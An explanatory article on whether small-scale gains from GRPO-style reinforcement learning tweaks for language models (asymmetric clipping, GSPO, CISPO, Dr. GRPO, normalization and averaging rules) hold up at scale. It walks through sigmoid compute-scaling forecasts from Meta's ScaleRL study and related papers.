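# Do small-scale gains from reinforcement learning tweaks for language models hold up at scale?

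## What are the tweaks, and what would it mean for a gain to hold up?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes answers to a mathematics problem, for example, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes correct answers more likely. Developers use this method after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Much of recent models' ability to work through long problems before they answer comes from it.

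Much of this training descends from one algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Researchers have since proposed many tweaks, which are single changes to the algorithm, such as a new limit on the size of an update or a new way of averaging over tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, put the number of 2025 papers on reinforcement learning for language models in the hundreds. Much of the evidence for individual tweaks comes from short runs on small models, which leaves open whether the gains hold up in longer runs or on larger models.

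### One training step

Each step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the model samples a group of complete answers, called rollouts, commonly 8 or 16. A checker gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The checker compares the final answer with the known solution for math problems and runs tests for programming problems.

The algorithm turns each rollout's reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the rollout scored than the average for its prompt. The advantage sets the size and direction of the update, with a positive advantage raising the probability of the rollout's tokens and a negative one lowering it. Because the checker scores only the outcome, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. When a mistake at the end gives a solution a negative advantage, the update therefore pushes down the correct early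 steps as well as the mistake.

GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the value model, to estimate how promising each partial answer is. That network is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. GRPO drops the value model and instead compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

Developers generate a large batch of rollouts at once to keep their hardware busy, then split it into pieces and update the model several times from the same batch. After the first update, the remaining rollouts come from an earlier version of the model, so training on them is off-policy. The algorithm corrects for this mismatch with an importance ratio, which is a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it.

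### The GRPO objective

GRPO adjusts the model's parameters to increase the quantity J(θ):

$$
J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1+\dots+J_G}{G}\right],\qquad
J_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}
$$

$$
\ell_{i,t}=\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}
$$

$$
r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})},\qquad
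A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}
$$

θ stands for the model's parameters, and 𝔼 is the average over prompts q and the rollouts sampled for them. G is the number of rollouts per prompt, o_i is the i-th rollout, and |o_i| is its length in tokens. o_{i,t} is the t-th token of that rollout, and o_{i,<t} is everything before it. J_i is the i-th rollout's contribution to the total, and ℓ_{i,t} is the contribution of its t-th token. π_θ gives probabilities under the current model, π_old gives them under the version that produced the rollouts, and r_{i,t} is the importance ratio between the two. R_i is the reward and A_i is the advantage. D_KL measures how far the model's token probabilities have drifted from those of a frozen reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for that drift. Many later recipes omit the drift term, where a recipe is the full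 set of algorithm choices in one run.

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage and its probability has risen by more than 20 percent since the rollout, the clip and the minimum together make the expression constant, so the token stops contributing to the update. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once its probability has fallen by more than 20 percent.

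This brake had almost no effect in the original experiments. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update after each round of sampling, when the ratio still equals 1, and limited answers to 1,024 tokens. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, made 16 updates per round and allowed answers of up to 20,480 tokens. Several of the best-known tweaks therefore fix problems with GRPO under conditions quite unlike those of its first tests, which suggests that their value may depend on the setting.

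### Tweaks to the ratio and the clip

*DAPO* combines several tweaks, and the most widely copied is its asymmetric clip. With ε at 0.2 in both directions, a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect. A token that starts at 0.9 has a nominal limit of 1.08, which a probability can't reach. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely tokens, and the model's answers to a prompt can become nearly identical early in training. *DAPO* keeps the lower ε at 0.2 and raises the upper one to 0.28.

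The new rule raises the limit for the token at probability 0.01 from 0.012 to 0.0128. This small difference compounds because the limit resets with every new batch. If ten batches in a row push the token to its limit, its probability ends near 0.06 under the old rule and near 0.12 under the new one.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, object to the token-level ratio itself. Importance weighting corrects a mismatch between two probability distributions when one averages over many samples. GRPO has a single sample at each token position, so in their view the ratio mostly adds noise, and the noise accumulates as answers get longer. Their algorithm, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole rollout:

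$$
s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}
$$

GSPO's ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Averaging over a whole rollout keeps it very close to 1, so the paper uses a narrow clipping range, from 0.0003 below 1 to 0.0004 above. GSPO keeps or drops entire rollouts and weights all tokens equally within each rollout it keeps.

Part of the case for GSPO concerns mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In a 48-layer model, Zheng and colleagues found that a single update changed roughly 10 percent of the experts activated for the same rollout. This makes token ratios fluctuate sharply, while the likelihood of the whole answer stays fairly steady.

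CISPO, which the developer MiniMax introduced in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), starts from a complaint about which tokens the clip removes. Words such as "However" and "Wait" often mark the points where a line of reasoning turns. They are rare, so the model gives them low probabilities, and their ratios shoot up after the first update. The clip then shuts them out of the remaining updates on that batch. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates per batch, so the loss was considerable, and the report found *DAPO*'s higher upper bound less effective as a remedy there. CISPO caps the ratio and keeps the token. Each token contributes

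$$
\mathrm{sg}\big(\min(r_{i,t},\,c)\big)\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})
$$

where c is the cap and sg, for stop-gradient, tells the software to treat the value in the brackets as a fixed number. Past the cap a token continues to count, with weight c. MiniMax concedes that capping the weights makes the gradient slightly biased.

To see how these rules differ, suppose a correct rollout of 1,000 tokens contains one token whose probability has doubled since sampling, while the other 999 have not changed. GRPO and *DAPO* drop only that token, because its ratio of 2 exceeds their upper limits of 1.2 and 1.28. Under GSPO, the ratio for the whole rollout is the thousandth root of 2, or about 1.0007. This exceeds the upper limit of 1.0004, so GSPO drops all 1,000 tokens, while CISPO drops none.

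### Tweaks to the advantage

If two of a prompt's eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. GRPO then gives each correct rollout an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about 1.73, and each incorrect one about −0.58.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue for removing the division by the standard deviation. Their version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), only subtracts the mean, which leaves 0.75 and −0.25. The ratio between the two numbers is unchanged, so within this one prompt the division affects only their scale.

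Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect across prompts. If seven of the eight rollouts are correct, the standard deviation falls to about 0.331, and the one wrong answer gets an advantage of about −2.65 under GRPO, compared with −0.875 under Dr. GRPO. Prompts that are very easy or very hard for the model have small standard deviations, so they gain weight relative to the rest, which Liu, Chen and colleagues call a difficulty bias.

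Another option is to divide by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch. *REINFORCE++* (2025) favors this, arguing that the statistics of a large batch, such as 1,024 rollouts, approach constants, so the bias from dividing by them shrinks. The term "batch-level normalization" is used for two formulas. In the version that Liu, Liu and colleagues write out, both the mean and the standard deviation come from the batch. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a large Meta study that tested many of these tweaks, subtracts the prompt's own mean and takes only the standard deviation from the batch. The table applies all four rules to a toy batch containing only the two prompts above.

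| Rule | 2 of 8 correct: right answer | 2 of 8 correct: wrong answer | 7 of 8 correct: right answer | 7 of 8 correct: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO: prompt mean, prompt standard deviation | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| Dr. GRPO: prompt mean, no division | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.13 | −0.88 |
| Prompt mean, batch standard deviation | 1.51 | −0.50 | 0.25 | −1.76 |
| Batch mean, batch standard deviation | 0.88 | −1.13 | 0.88 | −1.13 |

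Subtracting the prompt's mean reward and dividing by the batch's standard deviation gives answers the same relative weights as Dr. GRPO, because every answer in the batch is divided by the same number. Only the scale differs. Subtracting the batch's mean instead gives a correct answer the same credit whether the prompt was hard or easy. Answers to a prompt that the model always solves then still get positive credit, while the other three rules give them zero.

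How much does the division matter to the update as a whole? Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, answer with a short calculation. Write k for the number of correct rollouts out of G and σ for the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1,

$$
\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}
$$

Let s̄₊ be the average gradient of log-probability over the correct rollouts, and s̄₋ the same average over the incorrect ones. Each correct rollout has the GRPO advantage (G − k)/(Gσ) and each incorrect one has −k/(Gσ). Adding up all G contributions and dividing by G gives the difference s̄₊ − s̄₋ multiplied by k(G − k)/(G²σ). Since k(G − k)/G² equals σ², that factor is simply σ, and the update g for the prompt is

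$$
g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)
$$

The update points from the incorrect answers towards the correct ones, and its strength equals the standard deviation, σ. Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. Dr. GRPO omits the division by σ, so the strength of its update is σ² instead of σ. *DAPO* keeps the division but adds dynamic sampling, which discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong, since σ is then zero, and samples more prompts until the batch is full.

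The identity shows that both algorithms learn most from contested prompts, if the contrast s̄₊ − s̄₋ is of similar size. With seven of eight answers correct, GRPO's update has strength 0.33, against 0.50 for an even split. Under Dr. GRPO the figures are 0.11 and 0.25. GRPO's division therefore only narrows the gap, raising the strength of the seven-of-eight prompt from 44 percent of the even-split strength to 66 percent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes GRPO's formula as responding most strongly to nearly decided prompts and hardly at all to contested ones. That is right about the single wrong answer in the worked example, with its −2.65, but wrong about the prompt as a whole.

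The division also changes what the training maximizes. Let p be the model's pass rate on a prompt, the share of its sampled answers that are correct. Without the division, the algorithm maximizes the average of p. With the division and large groups, it maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p, whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)). One extra percentage point on a prompt the model solves 5 percent of the time therefore counts about 2.3 times as much as one on a prompt it solves half the time. Whether that is a bias or a sensible emphasis on hard problems depends on what the developer wants.

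The zero groups that *DAPO* discards are common. If each of G independent rollouts is correct with probability p, the chance that all are correct or all are wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For eight rollouts, that is less than 1 percent when p is one half and about 66 percent when p is 0.05. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the overall share at 44 percent. These groups contribute no gradient even if they are kept. Discarding them lets each batch contain more useful prompts but requires generating more rollouts.

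The identity covers only right-or-wrong rewards and the first update after sampling, when the ratio is 1, and it leaves out clipping and length normalization. Under those conditions, three algorithms with separate justifications differ by one operation on one number. Another familiar variant, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. Its advantages equal Dr. GRPO's multiplied by G/(G − 1), a constant that the learning rate absorbs.

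### Tweaks to the averaging

GRPO's formula averages over the tokens in each rollout before it averages over rollouts. Each rollout therefore has the same total weight, so a token in a long answer counts for less than a token in a short one. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens both have an advantage of −0.58, each token in the longer answer receives a tenth of the penalty that each token in the shorter one receives.

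Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that dividing by |o_i| biases GRPO towards shorter correct answers and longer incorrect ones. They divide by a constant instead, such as the maximum permitted length. *DAPO* identifies a similar problem, but adds up the terms for all the tokens in a prompt's group and divides by the total number of tokens, so that every token in the group counts equally. CISPO uses the same average.

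*DAPO* calls its rule a token-level loss, but Khatri and colleagues call the same rule a prompt average because each prompt keeps equal weight in the batch. They use "token average" only for a rule that pools every token in the batch regardless of prompt. A developer who reads that token averaging works well needs to check which rule the writer means.

### Contradictory advice

The papers' recommendations conflict. *DeepSeekMath* divides by the standard deviation of the group. Liu, Chen and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, say that this step biases training, and *REINFORCE++* uses the standard deviation of the batch instead. *DAPO*, which appeared in the same month as Dr. GRPO, keeps the group-level division but changes how the loss is averaged. *DeepSeekMath* averages over each answer first. *DAPO* and the Dr. GRPO paper both treat that as a mistake but replace it with different rules.

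Each position has a coherent argument about mechanism. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation does inflate individual advantages, and long answers do dilute their own penalties. But these arguments establish the direction of an effect and little about its size, and they don't show whether another part of the recipe already compensates. For example, the effect of removing the division depends on the reward convention. *DAPO* scores answers +1 and −1, while Liu, Chen and colleagues use 1 and 0. Under GRPO the choice makes no difference, because the standard deviation doubles along with the spread of rewards and the two cancel. Without the division, switching from 1 and 0 to +1 and −1 doubles every advantage, and with it the effective size of the update, so two teams that both test "no division" could be running different experiments.

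Liu, Liu and colleagues think the papers probably give conflicting advice because they differ in experimental settings, training data and starting models. If so, resolving the conflict requires comparing the tweaks with everything else fixed, and at more than one scale.

### Three kinds of scale, four possible outcomes

"At scale" can mean training the same model for longer with more compute, training a larger model, or using larger batches (more rollouts per step) or longer contexts (more tokens per answer). Khatri and colleagues vary these separately, and the mechanics above may explain why a gain could hold up for one kind of scaling and fail for another.

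As a run gets longer, the model solves more of its training prompts on every attempt, so unanimous groups become more frequent and dynamic sampling has more groups to filter out. *DAPO* reports this increase in prompts with perfect scores. Larger models often use a mixture-of-experts design, which has the unstable token ratios that motivated GSPO. Larger batches usually bring more updates per round of sampling, which is when the clipping rules start to matter, and longer answers increase the length bias that Dr. GRPO and *DAPO* were designed to remove. A short test on a small model with brief answers can therefore miss a tweak's benefit as easily as exaggerate it, though none of these changes guarantees that a tweak will help more at scale.

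Suppose that after 1,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour), the baseline has a pass rate of 40 percent and the version with the tweak has 44 percent. After 10,000 GPU-hours, the baseline is at 55 percent. The gain has persisted if the tweaked run is still clearly ahead, say at 59 percent. It has vanished if the two training curves have merged and the tweak no longer saves any compute. It has reversed if the tweaked run has stalled at 52 percent, in which case the short test favored the wrong version. The tweak may also have changed only the speed of training. In that case, both runs approach the same ceiling, the pass rate at which a training curve levels off, but the tweaked run reaches any given pass rate below it with less compute.

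A gain that has vanished is easy to confuse with a change in training speed, because both leave the two runs with equal scores near the ceiling. They can be told apart by how much compute each run needed to reach the same pass rate earlier on. A tweak that halves the compute for a given result is valuable even if it never raises the best achievable score, and a compute multiplier expresses that saving. But only the ceiling matters to a developer who intends to train until progress stops.

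## Can a short training run predict a long one?

Most developers can't afford to train every candidate recipe until progress stops, so they need a way to estimate from a shorter run where each one's performance will level off. Pretraining teams already do something similar when they forecast a large model's performance from a series of small ones. In October 2025, Khatri and colleagues proposed a method for reinforcement learning that fits a curve to the first part of a run and extends it to predict the rest. They test the prediction by continuing the run and checking whether the later results fall on the curve.

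### The curve

The curve is an S-shaped function, or sigmoid:

$$
R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}
$$

R(C) is the pass rate on held-out problems after C GPU-hours of training. R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling, so A − R₀ is the largest possible gain. Dividing that by 1 + (C_mid/C)^B gives the gain achieved after C GPU-hours.

C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its gain, since the denominator equals 2 when C = C_mid. B sets the steepness. To find the compute needed for a share s of the total gain, rearrange the formula:

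$$
C=C_{\mathrm{mid}}\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/B}
$$

Reaching 90 percent of the gain takes 9^(1/B) times C_mid, which is nine times C_mid if B is 1 and three times if B is 2. A run with a high B can still be slow if its C_mid is large.

Another rearrangement turns the curve into a straight line:

$$
\log\frac{R-R_0}{A-R}=B\log C-B\log C_{\mathrm{mid}}
$$

The left side compares the gain already made with the gain still to come. It rises with slope B when plotted against the logarithm of compute. When two recipes have nearly the same ceiling, Khatri and colleagues refit both curves with the ceiling fixed at the average of the two, then compare the slopes.

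The formula assumes a fixed model and dataset, so adding compute means making more passes over the same problems. A is therefore the ceiling for one combination of model, dataset and recipe. Reinforcement learning on other problems could take the same model past it.

### Fitting the curve

Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 randomly chosen prompts from Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 math problems, and trained on the rest. Every 100 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each held-out prompt, and the average pass rate became one point on the plot. Because each point averages 16,000 answers to the same prompts, random sampling adds less than half a percentage point of noise.

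The fit usually leaves out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems, when the pass rate rises quickly and almost linearly. Less stable recipes often plateau early or deviate from the curve. To fit the remaining points, the researchers try every ceiling from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005 with each of 100 values of C_mid between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours. They find the best B for each pair and keep the combination with the smallest squared error. They do not fit R₀, and the paper does not give its value.

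A short run produces few readings, which limits how well it can predict a long one. Most runs took about 1,500 GPU-hours per 1,000 steps. At that rate, an ablation of 4,000 GPU-hours, the usual length in the study's first round, leaves about 17 readings after the cut for estimating three parameters.

### The 100,000 GPU-hour forecast

In the main test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters using ScaleRL, a recipe built from the best settings in their ablations. They fitted a curve to the readings between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, which gave A = 0.645 and B = 1.70, and then continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours. The later readings stayed close to the extended curve, and the pass rate leveled off near 0.65. In the study's smaller 16,000 GPU-hour ablations, fits to the first 8,000 GPU-hours also predicted the rest of the runs.

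The forecast is less impressive because little of the gain remained to be predicted. This run's C_mid was 10,909, so by the formula it had made 93 percent of its total gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and 98 percent at 100,000. If R₀ was between 0.30 and 0.40, the second half of the run added only 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points, so a forecast of no change after 50,000 GPU-hours would have been off by only that much. The shorter test has the same weakness, since with ScaleRL's standard parameters a run has made about 90 percent of its gain by 8,000 GPU-hours.

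Khatri and colleagues describe their fits as using only the initial stages of training. That makes this fit sound earlier than it was, because the run was already close to its ceiling. The recipe stayed stable for another 50,000 GPU-hours and flattened where the fit predicted, which is useful to know because some competing recipes collapsed much sooner. But the test doesn't show that 5,000 GPU-hours would have been enough to forecast 100,000.

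There is a mathematical reason to doubt that they would. Well below C_mid, the curve is approximately

$$
R(C)\approx R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{C_{\mathrm{mid}}^{\,B}}\,C^B
$$

Early readings therefore determine the ratio of A − R₀ to C_mid^B, but not either value separately. Suppose two runs both have a B of 1.70. One will eventually gain 15 points and has its midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours, while the other will gain 30 points and has its midpoint at about 15,000. After 2,000 GPU-hours, each has gained 0.9 points. After 5,000, they have gained 3.5 and 4.0 points, a difference close to the noise in a single reading. By 100,000 GPU-hours, the gains are 14.7 and 28.8 points. A fit can't pin down the ceiling with much precision until it includes some of the bend in the curve.

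### Sigmoid or power law

Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, which here would be

$$
R(C)=A-\frac{D}{C^B}
$$

where D is a constant. Khatri and colleagues tried this on the 100,000 GPU-hour run and rejected it. Fitted to readings from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually answer every problem correctly. When they started the window at 5,000 instead, the ceiling dropped to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 with both windows, and 0.655 when they fitted it to the whole run from the first reading.

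Late in a run, when C is much larger than C_mid, the sigmoid reduces to the power law with D = (A − R₀)C_mid^B. The two curves differ in the middle of the run. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, a power law flattens from the beginning, while a sigmoid first steepens and then flattens. This run's midpoint is at about 11,000 GPU-hours, and the readings before it come from the steepening part. A power law can fit those readings only if most of its flattening comes later, which raises the estimated ceiling. Khatri and colleagues recovered the right ceiling from a power law only with late windows such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, when a forecast is much less useful.

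This is good evidence against fitting a power law to early data, although the paper reports the comparison in detail for only one run. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the search grid allowed sigmoid ceilings only up to 0.800, which ruled out an estimate like 1.0. But the estimated ceiling was 0.645, well below that limit, so the limit probably made no difference.

### When the early leader loses

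The strongest practical reason to fit a curve is that the run ahead in a short test may have the lower ceiling. Khatri and colleagues found this when they varied batch size. With 768 rollouts per batch, ScaleRL has A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542. With 2,048 rollouts, it has A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. The larger batch needs more than four times as much compute to reach its halfway point, but its ceiling is 3.5 points higher.

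Raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 while keeping the smaller batch produced a similar pattern. The ceiling again rose from 0.610 to 0.645, and C_mid rose from 2,542 to 11,272. B barely changed, from 1.92 to 1.89, so the rise in C_mid accounts for nearly all of the slowdown.

The table shows the formula's results with these parameters. Because the paper doesn't report R₀, the calculation uses an assumed starting pass rate of 0.35 for all three runs.

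| GPU-hours | 768 rollouts, 14,000 tokens | 2,048 rollouts, 14,000 tokens | 768 rollouts, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 55.4% | 41.2% | 40.2% |
| 16,000 | 60.3% | 54.4% | 54.5% |
| 34,000 | 60.8% | 60.8% | 61.2% |
| 50,000 | 60.9% | 62.4% | 62.8% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 63.8% | 64.0% |

At 5,000 GPU-hours, the smaller batch leads by 14 points. It still leads by 6 at 16,000, the length of the study's longer ablations, and the larger batch catches up at about 34,000. If R₀ is 0.40, the larger batch catches up at roughly 30,000 GPU-hours, and if R₀ is 0.30, at roughly 38,000. Over the same range of R₀, longer answers catch up with shorter ones between about 28,000 and 35,000 GPU-hours. The paper's plots also show the smaller batch and the shorter answers ahead at first and behind later.

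Batch size and answer length are settings, but an algorithm tweak that sped up early training and lowered the ceiling would produce the same pattern. For this reason, Khatri and colleagues advise first choosing whatever raises the ceiling, then improving efficiency. But for a developer with only 10,000 GPU-hours, the small batch is the better choice because it is still ahead by about 10 points when the run ends.

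The best number of rollouts per problem may also depend on the budget. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the compute-optimal number rises as the budget grows and then levels off, so the best number in a small test would be too low for a larger run. Khatri and colleagues saw little effect when they varied the number from 8 to 32 and held the total batch size fixed, but they suspected clearer differences might appear with batches above 2,000.

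### How precise is the ceiling?

Khatri and colleagues ran ScaleRL three times independently with the same settings. The fitted ceilings varied by at most ±0.015, which they rounded up to an error margin of ±0.02. They give no general margin for B because its uncertainty depends on the fitted ceiling.

Three runs are few for estimating a spread, and these three used the most stable recipe in the study, so the margin may be too narrow for others. The tests with different numbers of rollouts per problem give some reason to think so:

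| Rollouts per problem | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.585 | 2.44 |
| 16 | 0.610 | 1.92 |
| 24 | 0.590 | 2.22 |
| 32 | 0.595 | 2.07 |

Khatri and colleagues consider these four curves essentially unchanged, although their ceilings (A) span 0.025. There is no obvious reason for 16 rollouts to give a higher ceiling than both 8 and 24. More likely, a slightly higher ceiling with a slower approach fits the readings about as well as a lower ceiling with a faster one. This would explain why B falls whenever A rises in this table. If so, small differences in either parameter mean little on their own.

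The margin also means that the fits predict which run will win much more reliably than when it will take the lead. The ceilings for the two batch sizes differ by 0.035, which is more than the 0.02 margin, so the larger batch probably does have the higher ceiling. But if the small batch's true ceiling were 0.630 instead of 0.610, with R₀ still at 0.35, the curves would cross at about 60,000 GPU-hours instead of 34,000. If it were 0.590, they would cross at about 25,000.

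### Runs that leave the curve

The sigmoid can only rise towards its ceiling, so it can't represent a run that gets worse, as happened with several of the recipes in the study. The baseline for the first ablations broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a GRPO recipe modeled on DeepSeek's became unstable after 6,000. In both cases a growing share of answers hit the length limit before they were finished. With 768 rollouts per batch, training usually broke down once 10 to 15 percent of answers were cut off, and performance didn't recover without intervention.

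A forecast from this curve therefore holds only if the run stays stable, which a clean fit to the first 3,000 GPU-hours doesn't guarantee. Developers can watch the share of unfinished answers as a separate warning sign. On the 8-billion-parameter model, ScaleRL kept that share below 5 percent for more than 90 percent of training.

Other researchers have run into the same limit. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used sigmoids for most of its reinforcement learning runs. For unstable runs, it instead took the best score before the collapse, or within the compute budget, as the ceiling. This rule is reasonable for recording results, but it can't be used to predict them.

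Excluding unstable runs also limits the claim that reinforcement learning scales predictably. Khatri and colleagues found that the forecasts matched measurements from the extended runs for stable recipes such as ScaleRL and MiniMax's. But developers run short tests partly to learn whether a recipe will keep working, and a good fit on stable recipes doesn't show that.

### Which problems does the forecast cover?

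Khatri and colleagues deliberately drew the held-out problems from the same dataset as the training problems. This follows the practice in pretraining, and they doubt that outside benchmarks are the right measure for studying predictable scaling. However, a forecast of the pass rate on such problems may not hold for general ability. In their smaller-batch runs, scores on outside benchmarks stagnated early while the validation pass rate kept rising, so the curve fitted to the pass rate would not have shown the stagnation.

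Most of the runs also use one 8-billion-parameter model and one math dataset. The few exceptions are encouraging. A joint run on math and programming problems produced clean curves for both subjects, and a run on a larger mixture-of-experts model followed its forecast.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the curve on outside benchmarks. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, once on math problems alone and once on math and programming problems. They fitted the sigmoid and a simpler, log-linear formula to the results of the first 200 steps. In the log-linear formula, every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. They then extended both runs to step 350, at nearly twice the compute.

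Over the first 200 steps, the log-linear and sigmoid formulas both fitted very well and were often almost indistinguishable. They diverged only in the extended training. The math-only run stayed closer to the log-linear forecast. The mixed run flattened, so the log-linear formula overshot by more and more, and the sigmoid did better on the average score and on several individual benchmarks. Forecasts for math benchmarks were reliable in both runs, but those for programming and planning were much less reliable.

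The parameters of the 100,000 GPU-hour run help explain why the formulas are so hard to tell apart. If R₀ is 0.35, the doublings of compute just before and just after the midpoint each add 7.8 points, which fits a log-linear rule, where every doubling adds the same amount. The next doubling adds 4.4 points and the one after that 1.7, but a run that stops soon after its midpoint gives almost no sign of this slowdown.

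Cheng and colleagues also derived both formulas from a simplified mathematical model of training, in which the language model learns to choose among a fixed set of reasoning strategies. Each formula approximates the language model's progress over a limited range, with an error that grows no faster than the square of the range's width. An excellent fit within one range is therefore poor evidence that either formula describes the whole run.

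### Can early data identify a ceiling at all?

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, are more doubtful about estimating ceilings. They trained small language models on chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, a setup that took little enough compute to test many combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. They argue that a run must reach the plateau before anyone can reliably identify the sigmoid's ceiling, and most of their runs didn't. They instead used a log-linear fit, which estimates only the local rate of improvement. Only the runs of their 20-million-parameter model constrained the full sigmoid well enough to analyze its ceiling.

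This objection is compatible with Khatri and colleagues' results, because the 100,000 GPU-hour run was well past its bend when they made the forecast. It is a stronger objection to their first-round ablations, which stopped at around 4,000 GPU-hours. A run with ScaleRL's parameters would have made about 70 percent of its gain by then, enough to show some of the bend. A slower recipe with its midpoint near 11,000 GPU-hours would have made only about 15 percent, so its estimated ceiling would be close to a guess.

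Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, fitted the same sigmoid to the progress of models learning to write formal mathematical proofs. The fits remained stable when they removed the last 10, 20 or 30 percent of the data points. When they dropped half the points at random, the fitted ceiling varied by 1.1 percent, and they treat smaller differences between methods with caution. However, they measured the share of training problems solved at least once so far, which can never fall and is therefore easier to fit than a pass rate on new problems. They present the fitted ceilings as a supplement to long runs, not a replacement.

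### Agentic tasks

Agentic training, in which a model takes a series of actions with tools or software, is a harder test because the environment changes in response to the model, and the evidence is less direct. *EdgeBench* (2026) fitted a sigmoid to the average score of five models on 134 tasks and used the first 6.5 hours to forecast the result at 12 hours, with errors below one point on a 100-point scale. But the curve plots score against time spent interacting with the environments, not against training compute as in Khatri and colleagues' formula. The fit also depended on averaging, because results on single tasks were noisy and the error shrank steadily as more tasks were included.

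He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, question whether compute is the right variable for predicting performance. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model twice with GRPO, using the same number of tokens and the same amount of compute, but divided the training data differently among environments, tasks and repeated attempts. The success rates ended 14 percentage points apart, so no curve with compute as its only input can fit both runs.

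They therefore fitted a separate power law to each kind of data, using the negative logarithm of the success rate as the loss. For math and programming with tools, their exponents imply that doubling the number of distinct environments removes about 25 percent of the loss that more environments could remove. The equivalent figure is about 16 percent for tasks and 7 percent for repeated attempts at the same task. These results are compatible with the sigmoid, which holds the training data fixed, but they mean that each fit applies only to the data it was made on. A developer who changes the mix of environments halfway through a project has to estimate the curve again.

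*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) goes further and argues that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary reinforcement learning environments. It points out that the training data in reinforcement learning change as the agent's behavior changes, whereas pretraining data come from a fixed distribution. Khatri and colleagues' forecasts are a counterexample only for the case they tested, a stable recipe on a fixed set of problems with checkable answers.

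## Which tweaks survived Meta's ablation study?

Khatri and colleagues used their fitted curves to judge eight parts of a training recipe. They began with a baseline and changed one part at a time, in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the winning choices into ScaleRL and took them out one by one, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally, they compared ScaleRL with recipes modeled on those of other developers.

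Several tweaks raised the ceiling in the first round, in one case by 9 percentage points. In the second round, removing any one of the tested tweaks changed the ceiling by no more than the error margin of 0.02, and the remaining differences were mostly in efficiency. The same tweak could therefore look essential or almost useless, depending on the rest of the recipe.

### The baseline

The starting model had 8 billion parameters and had already been trained on worked solutions. Each run used 80 GPUs, 64 to generate answers and 16 to update the model. A first-round test took about two days, and a leave-one-out run took a little over eight. Every update used 768 answers, 16 for each of 48 prompts.

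The baseline algorithm was GRPO without the drift penalty and with *DAPO*'s asymmetric clip. To limit answer length, the software interrupted the model at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens by inserting an instruction to stop thinking and give its final answer.

### Scheduling

The first test compared two ways of dividing work among the GPUs. In the conventional scheme, PPO-off-policy, the generators produce a large batch of answers, and the trainers then split it into k pieces and make k updates. Some answers are much longer than others, so many GPUs sit idle until the last answer is finished.

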